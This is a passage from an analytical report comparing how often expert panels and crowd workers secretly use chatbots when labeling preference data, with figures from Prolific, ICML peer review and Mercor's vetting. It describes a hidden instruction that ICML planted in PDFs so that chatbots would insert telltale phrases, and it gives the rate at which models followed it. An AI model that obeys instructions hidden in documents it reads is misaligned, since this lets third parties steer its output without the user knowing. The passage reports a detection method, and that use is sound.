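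Adoption figures group very different users together. An art teacher who has a chatbot "clean up" her messages to parents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Americans are using AI at work*, 2026) counts as a user just as much as a lawyer who has a model review contracts all day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. These answers don't suggest that most frequent users have handed their thinking over to a model, though people are poor judges of their own mental effort.

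A little algebra shows how much this matters for an expert panel. Let u be the share of raters who use models at all, and k the share of labels for which those users consult one. If every rater produces the same number of labels, the assistance rate is

a = u × k

Adoption surveys estimate something like u, but they don't measure k. A developer might take 72% as u for a panel of doctors and, for lack of a better figure, Gallup's 50% of employees as u for a crowd. If the doctors who use models consult one on 5% of their labels, and the crowd's users do so on 10%, the assistance rate is 3.6% for the panel and 5% for the crowd. The panel's rate is lower even though a larger share of its members use models.

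With these values of u, the panel has the lower rate of model-assisted labels whenever its users consult a model less than 69% as often as the crowd's users do. If only daily users matter, the 2025 figures for legal professionals and all employees (28% and 10%) lower that threshold to 36%. The suppliers could therefore still be right despite these surveys, but only if professionals are considerably more restrained than crowd workers when a task forbids models. If the two groups obeyed a ban equally well, the expert panel would produce more model-assisted labels than the crowd, as the skeptics claim.

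Few of the professionals in these surveys have much experience following such a ban. Only 9% of 8am's respondents worked at a firm that actively enforced a written AI policy, while 43% said their firm had no formal policy and no plans for one, according to LawNext. A labeling project might be the first place where a lawyer from a firm with no policy has to follow an AI rule.

In Thomson Reuters' survey, 41% of law firms and 37% of tax firms had received instructions to use AI on some clients' work and not to use it on others'. This is the closest these surveys come to a labeling task that forbids models, but the figures don't show how many people followed the instructions. Many clients want their outside firms to use AI but have little idea whether they do, and a developer buying preference labels has much the same trouble telling whether the experts used models. Peer reviewers offer a better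 test, because they judge other people's work under explicit rules about models.

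## How often experts and crowds use models when asked for their own judgement

Crowd workers seem to use models less than their reputation suggests, while experts seem to use them more than the suppliers of expert labels imply. In the best study of a crowd, ChatGPT contributed to 1% of tasks. Among peer reviewers who had agreed not to use models, at least 1.5% submitted reviews written partly by one, and looser measures give much higher figures. But neither group was labeling preferences, and a peer review takes far longer than most crowd tasks, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that experts are worse at following a ban.

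### The crowd's rate, from chat logs

Researchers usually measure crowd workers' chatbot use by asking the workers or running detection software on their writing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat logs instead. Their data came from 408 people on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. These people used ChatGPT at least once a week and donated their chat histories and task records. The records cover 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. A submission is one person's work on one study, and it can contain a single answer or dozens.

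The team found 12,564 submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. Some of those messages had nothing to do with the study, so the team used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied an answer or a material part of one in each exchange. Explaining the instructions or polishing an answer the worker had already written did not count. That left 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.00% of all submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). A human coder checked 100 of the 12,564 and agreed with the model's classification on 88.

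However, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. Both figures can be true because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, so even workers who rarely used ChatGPT had many chances to use it at least once. If all the workers had made the same number of submissions, the earlier formula a = u × k would put k, the share of submissions on which users consulted ChatGPT, at about 1.5%. A developer who knew only that two-thirds of its raters had used a chatbot on the job might discard a dataset in which 99% of submissions were unassisted.

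Just 21 people, the top 5%, produced 64.1% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 258 or so who had ever used ChatGPT averaged ten each. Without the 21, the rate of assisted submissions drops to 0.40%. A developer that follows each rater across many tasks could therefore remove most of the problem by removing a handful of people, but this filter doesn't depend on credentials and works on a crowd as well as on an expert panel. The heaviest users may also be hard to spot, because the figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only about 5% or 6% of their submissions.

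People use chatbots even when they only have to click an answer. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% included help with a bounded answer, such as a choice or a rating, and 55.1% included help with something personal or subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation. A preference label is both bounded and subjective. The study doesn't report how many unassisted submissions asked for answers like these, so it gives no separate assistance rate for ratings. The researchers who had commissioned the work paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions they ruled on, including all 60 in which the chat log showed that their study had banned AI.

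A 1% rate of model use would do little damage to preference data. In the earlier ibuprofen example, if 1% of labels are assisted and the rater always adopts the chatbot's choice, the short answer's recorded share falls from 60% to 59.5%. So if crowds use models about as rarely when labeling preferences as they do in Prolific studies, an expert panel would have very little contamination to remove.

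The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower. It could be higher because about three-quarters of the 408 workers also used another chatbot, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the study had no access to those conversations. Workers who cheated heavily may also have declined to share their task records, although those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The rate could be lower because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 63% of Prolific workers in a follow-up survey, and people who rarely use it presumably get less help from it.

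The same team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11% said yes. The rest took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements in a list are true of them, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. That method gave an estimate of 14%, which is not significantly different.

Both figures look too low. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, the share should be at least about 43%. The classifier could explain part of the gap, since a few false positives barely change the rate but can make a worker who never used ChatGPT count as a user. Even so, self-reports probably miss a good deal of use, and much of the evidence on experts consists of self-reports.

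### Higher figures from other crowd studies

Suspected model use can vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. The flagged share was 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

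The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect organized fraud more than ordinary workers' habits, since about 41% of the participants there came from closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Even so, a developer might cut model assistance by a factor of ten just by switching from one crowd to another, without hiring professionals.

The 8% on Prolific is harder to reconcile with Sehgal and colleagues' 1%. Each participant took the survey once, so 8% of people is also 8% of submissions. But the 8% is only four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The survey also had several open-ended questions, and Xu and Malkin counted participants even if they used a model only to tidy up an answer. They flagged one person out of 50 in a ten-minute version of the survey, and none out of 50 in a version that asked people to agree not to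 use AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Xu and Malkin also cast doubt on labeling companies' common practice of treating suspiciously fast work as a sign of AI use. The participants they flagged took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That gap could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that checking for fast work would catch them.

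Older estimates for Prolific are even higher. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro had 161 workers summarize scientific abstracts, and estimated from the wording that a model had produced 33% to 35% of the summaries. The article appeared in February 2025 but describes an earlier period, since ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the team was writing it. They chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result shows how high the rate can go when workers are strongly tempted to use one.

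In a second experiment, with 720 workers, estimated model use was 27.6% when nothing discouraged it. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which made the text harder to copy. Gently asking workers to use their own words made no significant difference.

How often crowd workers use models therefore depends heavily on the task. Comparing two long chatbot answers is more tedious than ticking a box but less work than summarizing an abstract, so the rate for preference labels could plausibly fall anywhere between 1% and the levels that Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro found.

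### Peer reviewers who had agreed to use no model

Peer reviewers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, are the closest thing to an expert panel whose model use anyone has measured under a ban. The conference ran two policies side by side, a ban on LLM use and a more permissive policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said that both policies were fine. These reviewers also had a strong reason to comply, because the organizers could reject a reviewer's own papers for a breach.

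To catch violations, the organizers hid an instruction in each PDF telling any chatbot that read it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. They found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people. As punishment, they rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes about 34,000 by people whose policy let them use a model for some purposes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and 795 is 1.5% of those. The ban covered 63% of reviewers, or about 11,000 people, and the organizers caught 506 of them, between 4% and 5%. Only 51 of the 506 had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

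The 1.5% is a lower bound. The organizers calculated that the chance of even one false accusation among all 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000, but their trap could miss many reviewers who used a model. It worked only on those who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the output with both phrases intact. It could miss anyone who reworded the output, or who asked for the paper's weaknesses and then wrote them up themselves. Models also sometimes ignored the hidden instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the entire reviewing period. Model use would be even harder to catch this way in preference labels, because a click contains no text.

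Results under the permissive policy give a rough idea of how much the trap missed. The trap flagged 2.9% of the reviews written under that policy, while 91.5% of reviewers who answered an anonymous survey afterwards said they had used a model. Much of this use was permitted help, such as explaining a concept, and would rarely leave a telltale phrase in the review. But 16.2% said a model had drafted an outline or part of a review, which is much closer to what the trap was meant to catch. These figures can't be used to calculate a precise miss rate, because the 2.9% is a share of reviews and the 16.2% is a share of survey respondents.

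In the same survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. The organizers did not invite reviewers they had already caught to take the survey. Only about 7% of all reviewers answered, and winners of an award for good reviewing were overrepresented, though correcting for this barely changes the figure. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025), the organizers had predicted from a small survey that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant".

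Kim and colleagues also took reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and randomly assigned each of them to one. They then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban clearly changed behavior, but about 52% of the reviews written under it still seemed to contain a model's wording.

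This doesn't mean that half the reviewers broke the rules, because ICML exempted spelling and grammar checkers that use a language model, and Pangram might well classify text corrected by one as mixed. Pangram also makes mistakes, and it detects wording rather than who made the judgement, which is what a buyer of preference labels cares about.

Reviewers who had asked for the ban seem to have followed it more closely. In a separate sample, Pangram classified 59% of their reviews as human-written, compared with 47% for reviewers under the same ban who had no preference. That gap is about as large as the effect of the ban itself, though the samples were small and the true gap could be much narrower. Before telling recruits the rule, a supplier could similarly ask whether they would rather work with or without a model.

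For preference labels, the relevant figure would be the share of reviews in which a model supplied part of the judgement. That share is at least 1.5%. It could be well below the survey's 22.5%, which includes reviewers who used a model for only one of their roughly five reviews, or only to fix their English. It could also be above 22.5% if reviewers under-report their use, as Prolific workers seem to.

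The experiment found almost no effect on reviewers' scores. Across 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. However, the experiment could have detected only a large effect of models on experts' judgement, because the ban changed the apparent use of models in just 13% or so of reviews. If a model had shifted each of those scores by half a point in the same direction, the average would have moved by about 0.065, which is within the margin of error.

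The ICML results weaken the suppliers' argument about deterrence. Some reviewers risked having a paper rejected, which can mean losing months of work, presumably because they thought their chance of getting caught was close to zero. Those who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed. However, reviewers are volunteers or authors meeting an obligation, so a well-paid panel with a lighter workload might behave better.

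The evidence is mixed on whether expertise makes reviewers less likely to use a model. Some respondents argued that reviewers have less reason to rely on one when they receive papers in their own field, as the suppliers also say. But when Kim and colleagues asked the reviewers who hadn't used a model why, 62% cited the policy and only 12% said they didn't need one, so the policy seems to have restrained these experts more than their expertise did.

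### Reviewers under looser rules

Publishers' surveys count people who have used a model, so they can't show what share of judgements were made with a model's help. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, an announcement by the journal publisher Frontiers, reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. It draws on a survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025, in which 87% of early-career respondents used AI tools.

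IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, surveyed a few hundred researchers in the same year and found that 32% had used generative AI when reviewing papers. The most common use was to improve the grammar and flow of reviews they had written themselves. The second most common was to summarize the paper, which usually involves giving the model at least part of it. Most publishers forbid reviewers to do that with consumer chatbots, so some of the 32% probably broke a rule. 57% of respondents said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their own paper.

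ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers use models as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram's makers estimated that about 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026).

That estimate depends on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared a Pangram detector with a new one on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human work refined by a model. The new detector's figures were 5% and 61%. The totals for reviews involving a model are roughly similar (56% and 66%), but the detectors give very different figures for how often a model wrote the whole review, which matters much more for preference labels.

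Other checks partly support Pangram's higher figure. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identified 58 ICLR reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated, 50 of which Pangram had flagged as fully generated. Authors probably notice only blatant cases, though, so this is weak evidence about borderline ones. False alarms seem too rare to explain a figure above 20%, since *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) puts Pangram's error rate at about 3% for human reviews that a model had polished. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns of the opposite error, because a detector with only two classes probably underestimates how many reviews had some AI help.

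Pangram detected signs of model use in text from ICML experts under a total ban almost as often (52%) as in text from ICLR experts who were allowed to use models (56%). The two conferences had different reviewers, and the detector versions may differ, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

### Contractors who rate chatbot answers

Accounts from contractors on OpenAI's projects are more relevant, since part of their work is to rate and critique ChatGPT's answers, and they are banned from using AI. One of them told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another said that contractors post pieces of work in Slack channels to ask whether they are AI-generated, and that "usually the answer is yes."

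The report doesn't give a rate. "Tons" of people in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and contractors post only the work that already looks suspicious. Dismissals are a poor guide because a company that gets better at catching people may dismiss more of them even while fewer cheat. Mercor calls all its contractors experts, and Cox doesn't separate professionals from generalists. The report does rule out the most optimistic version of the suppliers' case, in which a contract, monitoring and the threat of removal stop the practice altogether.

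### What the crowd data suggest about experts

Sehgal and colleagues also found that a worker's odds of using ChatGPT on a given submission roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. The odds were higher on longer and better-paid tasks. Experts would probably score high on all three measures, since the professionals in adoption surveys use models a lot and suppliers pay experts well for tasks that can take hours. If the pattern carried over to experts, an expert panel would produce more model-assisted labels than a crowd.

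The difference might still be modest. Doubling the odds from a base rate of 1% gives about 2%, and doubling them again gives about 4%. The pattern may not extend to experts, because even Prolific's better-paid tasks pay far less than a specialist's hourly rate, which makes this a large extrapolation. Researchers may also pay more for demanding tasks, which could tempt people to use a chatbot whatever the fee. A randomized trial of pay would better separate the effect of pay from that of difficulty. Prolific workers ran almost no risk of losing their payment, whereas a panelist could lose a lucrative job.

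The trend counts against the skeptics' argument from habit. Model assistance on Prolific showed no detectable increase in more than three years, while chatbots went from a novelty to an everyday tool. Workers who use ChatGPT heavily also use it more on studies, but its general spread does not seem to have raised the overall rate.

### Which figures can be compared

| Population | Task | Rule on models | Method | Rate |
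|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who use ChatGPT weekly (Sehgal and colleagues) | Online studies of all kinds | Mostly unknown | Chat logs | 1.0% of submissions; 68% of workers at least once |
| Prolific workers (Sehgal and colleagues) | Online studies of all kinds | Mostly unknown | Self-report | 11–14% of workers at least once |
| Prolific workers (Xu and Malkin) | Five-minute survey | None | Copying and pasting, self-report | 8% of workers |
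| Prolific workers (Xu and Malkin) | Five-minute survey | Request not to use AI | Copying and pasting, self-report | 0 of 50 workers |
| Mechanical Turk workers (Xu and Malkin) | Five-minute survey | None | Copying and pasting, self-report | 83.7% of workers |
| Prolific workers (Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro) | Summarizing abstracts | None | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Prolific workers (Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro) | Summarizing abstracts | Request not to use a model, text shown as an image | Text classifier | 15.9% of summaries |
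| ICML reviewers (Kim and colleagues) | Peer review | Ban | Hidden phrases | At least 1.5% of reviews |
| ICML reviewers (Kim and colleagues) | Peer review | Ban | Self-report | 22.5% of reviewers |
| ICML reviewers assigned at random (Kim and colleagues) | Peer review | Ban | Pangram | 52% of reviews with signs of a model |
| ICML reviewers assigned at random (Kim and colleagues) | Peer review | Limited help allowed | Pangram | 65% of reviews with signs of a model |
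| ICLR reviewers (*Sem-Detect*) | Peer review | Allowed if disclosed | Two detectors | 56% and 66% of reviews with signs of a model |
| Researchers in the physical sciences (IOP Publishing) | Peer review | Varies by publisher | Self-report | 32% of respondents |
| Researchers in many fields (*Most peer reviewers now use AI*) | Peer review | Varies by publisher | Self-report | 53% of reviewers |
| Contractors on OpenAI projects (Cox) | Rating and critiquing chatbot answers | Ban | Interviews and documents | No rate |

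The fairest comparisons are within a single study. In Xu and Malkin's baseline survey, model use differed tenfold between two crowds doing the same task. The random assignment at ICML shows that a ban reduces experts' use of models but doesn't end it. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro's second experiment found a similar result for a crowd that was asked not to use models and faced an obstacle to using them.

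Self-reports come closest to a fair comparison of crowds and experts, and they show more admitted use among the experts. At most 14% of Prolific workers admitted to ever using AI on a study, whatever the study's rules, while 22.5% of ICML reviewers admitted to using a model at a single conference that had forbidden it. But the reviewers were machine-learning researchers, who may well use chatbots more than doctors or lawyers do, and the temptation to use one is much stronger when reviewing a stack of papers than when completing a short online study.

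Comparing the 1.0% from Prolific with the 52% from ICML would be unfair to experts, because Sehgal and colleagues excluded polishing, which Pangram detects. Comparing the 83.7% from Mechanical Turk with ICML's 1.5% would be just as unfair in the experts' favor, because the Mechanical Turk figure comes from a troubled platform with no ban, and the ICML figure comes from a trap that caught only careless copying.

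The 1.0% and 1.5% figures seem more comparable, because both count work to which a model contributed content. Even so, a review contains many judgements, each a chance to consult a model, while a Prolific submission may contain only one. Suppliers predict that experts under a ban will use models clearly less than crowds do, but the only comparison here that points that way is the unfair one with Mechanical Turk.

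## What credential checks establish and what they miss

Most credential checks end before labeling begins, so even a thorough one can't show that a rater later chose between two answers without a model's help. Such checks could still reduce model use if qualified people are more likely than others to follow a ban on it, but the evidence from peer review gives little reason to assume they are.

According to its guides for contractors, Mercor reviews the résumé first, then uses an AI interview and skills tests, and usually verifies identity only after someone has an offer. Identity is the better starting point, because an interview or test result doesn't mean much unless the supplier knows whose it is.

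### Identity

According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, contractors photograph a passport, national ID card or driver's license and record a short video of their face while turning their head left and right. Persona, an outside company, processes both and rejects pictures of an ID shown on a screen. Contractors usually repeat the check each time they accept a new offer.

Passing the check is good evidence that the document's owner was present at the time. The check also makes it hard for one person to open a dozen accounts under invented names. It is less effective against people who lend or sell their accounts, as some European workers do. Workers normally finish the check on a phone but do the paid work on a computer, so somebody else could sit down at the computer a minute later. Repeating the check at least means that anyone who buys an account will need its owner's help again at the next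 offer.

A more knowledgeable friend could also take the interview for a candidate if it comes before the identity check. Mercor keeps the interview recordings, so its staff could compare the face in the recording with the one in the identity check.

### Degrees, jobs and licences

Mercor first screens people who apply through LinkedIn on their profile and résumé, both of which they wrote themselves, so someone still has to verify the claims. Mercor's guides differ on how much of this the background check covers. The identity guide says the check covers employment and education history. The background check policy lists criminal records, sanctions lists, lawsuits and watchlists, but no step in which anyone contacts a university or a former employer. Mercor treats a cleared check as valid for five years and reuses it for new projects that need the same type of check.

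A buyer who needs cardiologists should ask what the supplier confirmed and with whom, especially after reports of unchecked degrees at Scale AI. Even a confirmed degree shows only that someone once completed a course of study.

Public registers offer stronger and more recent evidence for licensed professions. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) lets organizations look up the licence and disciplinary history of US doctors and physician assistants, for a fee per query. According to FSMB's *PDC FAQ*, the service leaves out dentists, nurse practitioners and podiatrists unless they also hold one of the qualifications it covers. A hospital can also pay for continuous monitoring, which includes changes in a licence's status and expiry date and alerts about sanctions, according to AMA's *Physician Profiles Standards*. For lawyers, the equivalent is a state bar's member search. Heritage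 Web's *Understanding License Verification* describes a directory of professionals whose members supply a link to the public record, or a copy of the licence if no public record exists.

Registers contain errors, and the Maryland Department of Health's *License Verification* disclaims any guarantee that its data are complete, reliable or current. A supplier also has to confirm that the entry belongs to the applicant, since anyone can copy a real doctor's name and licence number from a public website. Comparing the entry with the applicant's passport would mostly solve this problem. Mercor's policy mentions professional disciplinary databases for roles in finance and law but none for medicine, although the company also supplies medical experts.

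Many of the experts AI companies want work in fields that have no professional register. The recruits in Dzieza's feature, as 科技迷M published it, include chefs, archivists and management consultants, and one advert sought an expert in the humor of North American teenagers. To vet these people, a supplier has to rely on job history or test their skills directly.

### AI-run interviews

Mercor interviews candidates using software with a synthetic voice, which was called Melvin when Katya met it. Mercor's competitor micro1 has one called Zara, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Mercor's interviews usually last about 20 minutes. The software asks about the role and the candidate's résumé, then transcribes and evaluates the answers. Katya thought it had read her résumé.

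The main attraction is scale. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had conducted more than 100,000 interviews by February 2025. At 20 minutes each, those interviews would have taken one human interviewer about 17 years of full-time work.

A good interview shows that the person on camera can discuss their stated experience without much time to prepare, which is harder to fake than a résumé. It doesn't establish how much of each answer is their own. Mercor's *AI Interview* tells candidates not to have a language model compose their responses, but only some interviews require screen sharing, and a shared screen doesn't show a phone next to the laptop. Interviews are in English unless the listing specifies otherwise, so an excellent doctor with hesitant English could lose to a mediocre one who is fluent.

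Candidates can take a practice interview as often as they like and retake the real one up to three times. Hiring managers can see the number of retakes, which matters because repetition helps weak candidates most. Someone with a 20% chance of passing each attempt would have a 59% chance of passing at least one of four if the attempts were independent.

### What a passed test is worth

A skills test comes closest to measuring what the buyer is paying for, provided that the candidate takes it unaided. Mercor's *Assessments* forbids AI tools unless a test explicitly allows them, and some tests disable copying and pasting. But candidates take the tests at home, most tests have no strict time limit, and anyone can photograph or retype a question. Another supplier, iMerit, removes people from a project if it detects model use during selection and lets them appeal (iMerit, *AI Training & Integrity*),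 but this deters only candidates who expect to be caught.

A hypothetical example shows how much supervision matters. Suppose half of all applicants are genuine experts, who pass the test 90% of the time. The other applicants pass 20% of the time alone and 85% of the time with a model's help. If e is the share of applicants who are experts and q is the pass rate of the others, then

P(expert | pass) = 0.9e / (0.9e + (1 − e)q)

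Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are experts, and 450 of them pass a credential test. If a supervisor keeps models out of the room, 100 of the non-experts also pass, so the probability that an applicant who passes is an expert is 450/550, or 82%. If nobody supervises the test and all the non-experts use a model, 425 of them pass, and the probability falls to 450/875, or 51%. The buyer already knew that half the applicants were experts, so it learns almost nothing from the unsupervised test.

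If only half of the unqualified applicants cheat, the probability that someone who passes is an expert is 63%. The mix of applicants matters even more. If only one applicant in ten is an expert, that probability is 33% when the test is supervised and 11% when it isn't. An open advert for well-paid remote work could easily attract a pool like that, so it makes sense to check licences and job histories before testing anyone.

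Mercor allows only one submission for most of its tests, so weak candidates can't keep retaking them. However, it reuses the results across roles. Contrary Research gives the example of a physician who passes a test of diagnostic reasoning and does not have to requalify for each later project. This saves honest experts a lot of time, but someone who passes once with a model's help could also get onto several panels.

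### Paid trials and early work

Some projects give candidates a paid trial before making a full offer. According to Mercor's *Work Trials*, it typically takes four to six hours, which candidates may spread over several shifts. They must work independently, and the project lead reviews the result. The trial uses a task much like the real one and tests stamina and the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge.

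But the project lead sees only the finished work, not the tools the candidate used to produce it. A trial could even favor people who break the rules. If it asks for written medical answers, a candidate who submits a chatbot's answer may beat a doctor who writes their own, as the HealthBench results suggest.

Once the job starts, suppliers can review what a rater submits. Mercor defines quality assurance as a process for making sure that work meets standards such as accuracy and consistency, but a chatbot's work can meet both. If a supplier compares a rater's choices with gold answers, and a chatbot matches those answers as often as a good doctor does, the supplier cannot tell from the comparison which of them made the choices.

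Mercor's *LLM Usage* is more optimistic. It tells contractors that many prompts are designed to deceive even the most advanced models, and that it is "generally apparent" whether a person or a model wrote something. Using prompts that fool chatbots is a sensible way to detect chatbot use, because a rater who repeatedly makes the chatbot's mistake reveals that they are relying on it. But these prompts need constant replacement as models improve.

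A model's writing can also be hard to recognize. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert whose task was to write requests that a model would fail. After the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. Her knowledge of retail may have been genuine, but checking it beforehand could not have shown what she would do when the deadline shrank.

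### From a qualified rater to an unaided label

Better screening changes who is on the panel, and its effect on the assistance rate depends on how those people behave. Suppose that, in the two groups that passed the hypothetical test, experts use a model on 10% of their labels and everyone else uses one on 30%. The supervised test produces a panel that is 82% expert, with an assistance rate of 13.6%. The panel from the unsupervised test has a rate of 19.7%. Supervising the test therefore lowers the assistance rate by about six points, even though the labeling itself is unsupervised.

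If both groups use models equally often, the supervised test doesn't change the assistance rate. If the skeptics are right that professionals bring their habits of using models with them, the test raises it. With the two groups' rates swapped, the better-screened panel has an assistance rate of 26.4%, compared with 20.3% for the other panel. The developer may still prefer the better-screened panel, because experts who consult a model might be better at noticing its mistakes, but the defense is meant to reduce model assistance.

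### What a closed panel can add

A small panel of named people allows safeguards that are hard to apply to a crowd, the simplest being repeated contact. A developer that works with the same 50 doctors for a year can notice when one of them suddenly becomes faster or starts choosing longer answers, and can ask them to explain their choices in difficult cases. A doctor who had merely copied a chatbot's choices would struggle to explain them, though one who had read the chatbot's explanation might do quite well.

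Repeated contact with raters can also lead a platform to favor those who use chatbots. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's projects generate data on which raters produce the labels with the highest agreement, and these data improve how it matches experts to new projects. Shared chatbot use also raises agreement, so this matching could gradually fill a panel with raters who rely on a chatbot.

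References from former colleagues show whether a person is careful and follows rules, which no licence register records. Mercor has something similar in its peer endorsements, which contractors give each other in weekly surveys and at the end of projects. But teammates who know each other only through Slack can't easily tell who used a chatbot, and a company of Mercor's size can't know many of its raters personally.

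Supervised sessions are the strongest safeguard because someone can watch the panelists make their judgements. The panelists come to an office, leave their phones outside and label on computers that can't reach a chatbot. This protects only the labels they produce there, but those labels can serve as a benchmark for the rest.

Suppose a doctor agrees with a popular chatbot on 60% of pairs in the office and on 70% of similar pairs at home. If her unaided agreement is 60% in both places, and every label that carries the chatbot's choice naturally agrees with it, then

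0.70 = (1 − ad) × 0.60 + ad × 1

which makes ad 0.25. About a quarter of her labels at home would record the chatbot's choice instead of her own. With 200 pairs in each setting, the margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about nine points, so the developer would have only weak grounds for accusing her. Across 50 such doctors the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points, which is enough to detect a panel-wide ad of 3% or 4%, though not one of 1%.

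The method assumes that the doctors consult that chatbot and that supervision does not otherwise change how they choose, though people may well read more carefully when someone is watching. A developer could also use the method with crowd workers if it could get them into a room, but a small, stable panel makes this much more practical. This practical advantage seems a better argument for closed panels than the credentials.

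The remaining safeguard is the expert's professional reputation, but the industry's secrecy weakens it. According to Dzieza's feature, contracts forbid workers to tell even their colleagues who the client is, and one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in general terms. A television writer in the feature knew award-winning producers and directors who made their living from this work but didn't advertise it. If Mercor removed one of them for using a chatbot, their peers would probably never find out.

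Hundreds of ICML reviewers broke the ban even though they risked their own papers. This is an imperfect test of reputation, because authors don't learn their reviewers' names, and public exposure might deter people more than a private penalty does. But exposure raises only the loss, L, not the chance of getting caught, p. If a scandal would cost a dermatologist $100,000 and the chance of discovery for any one label is one in 10,000, the expected loss per label is $10, which she earns in less than three minutes at $250 an hour.

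For reputation to deter panelists from using models, a developer would also need a way to catch them, such as supervised sessions, and would have to make the consequences known outside the project. It might, for instance, publish the panelists' names and warn them that it would announce any removal. Some specialists would presumably refuse to join on those terms.

### What candidates give up

These checks require candidates to spend time and money and give up some privacy. Candidates are paid for only one work trial, however many they are offered, and are not paid for the rubric-writing bootcamp if they attend it while still applying. For the background check they must list every address from the past seven years, and Mercor doesn't reimburse the cost of official documents. The company collects résumés, interview recordings and the results of background checks. Mercor's *Data AI Usage* warns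 that deleting an account does not remove data from companies that may already have accessed it.

A 2026 data breach showed how serious the loss of privacy could be. On 1 April, Lisa Gill filed a class action against Mercor in federal court in California, alleging that a cyberattack had exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. The allegedly exposed material included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers.

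A complaint over the Mercor breach cites public reports of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity data, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. That combination would be useful to an impostor because it may include a person's face, voice, work history and passport. Persona requires the physical document, which makes a stolen scan harder to use, but other companies' checks may be less strict.

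Some of the claims concern what Mercor deliberately did with the data. In a suit filed on 21 April, which Law in Action identifies as Ananthula versus Mercor, the plaintiff alleges that the company shared background checks and other vetting data with its partners in breach of federal regulations. Plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of giving clients data from its monitoring of contractors' computers and of training AI models on recorded interviews. In its data policy, Mercor denies using interviews to train outside models, though the policy allows the company to train its own recommendation models on candidates' data. Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated the breach.

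These remain allegations, but they could affect who is willing to join an expert panel. A specialist with plenty of other work can easily refuse to hand over a passport, a video of her face and seven years of addresses for a project that may end within days, while someone who urgently needs the money has less choice. Stricter vetting might therefore make a buyer more certain of who is on the panel but drive away some of the experts it most wanted.

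## How far a model's advice changes an expert's label

A chatbot's advice harms preference data only when it changes the rater's choice. The harm depends on how often raters consult a model, how often they adopt its choice in place of their own, and how far its choices differ from theirs. Experts seem to defer to models less than lay raters do, but in several experiments they still gave up correct answers because a model disagreed.

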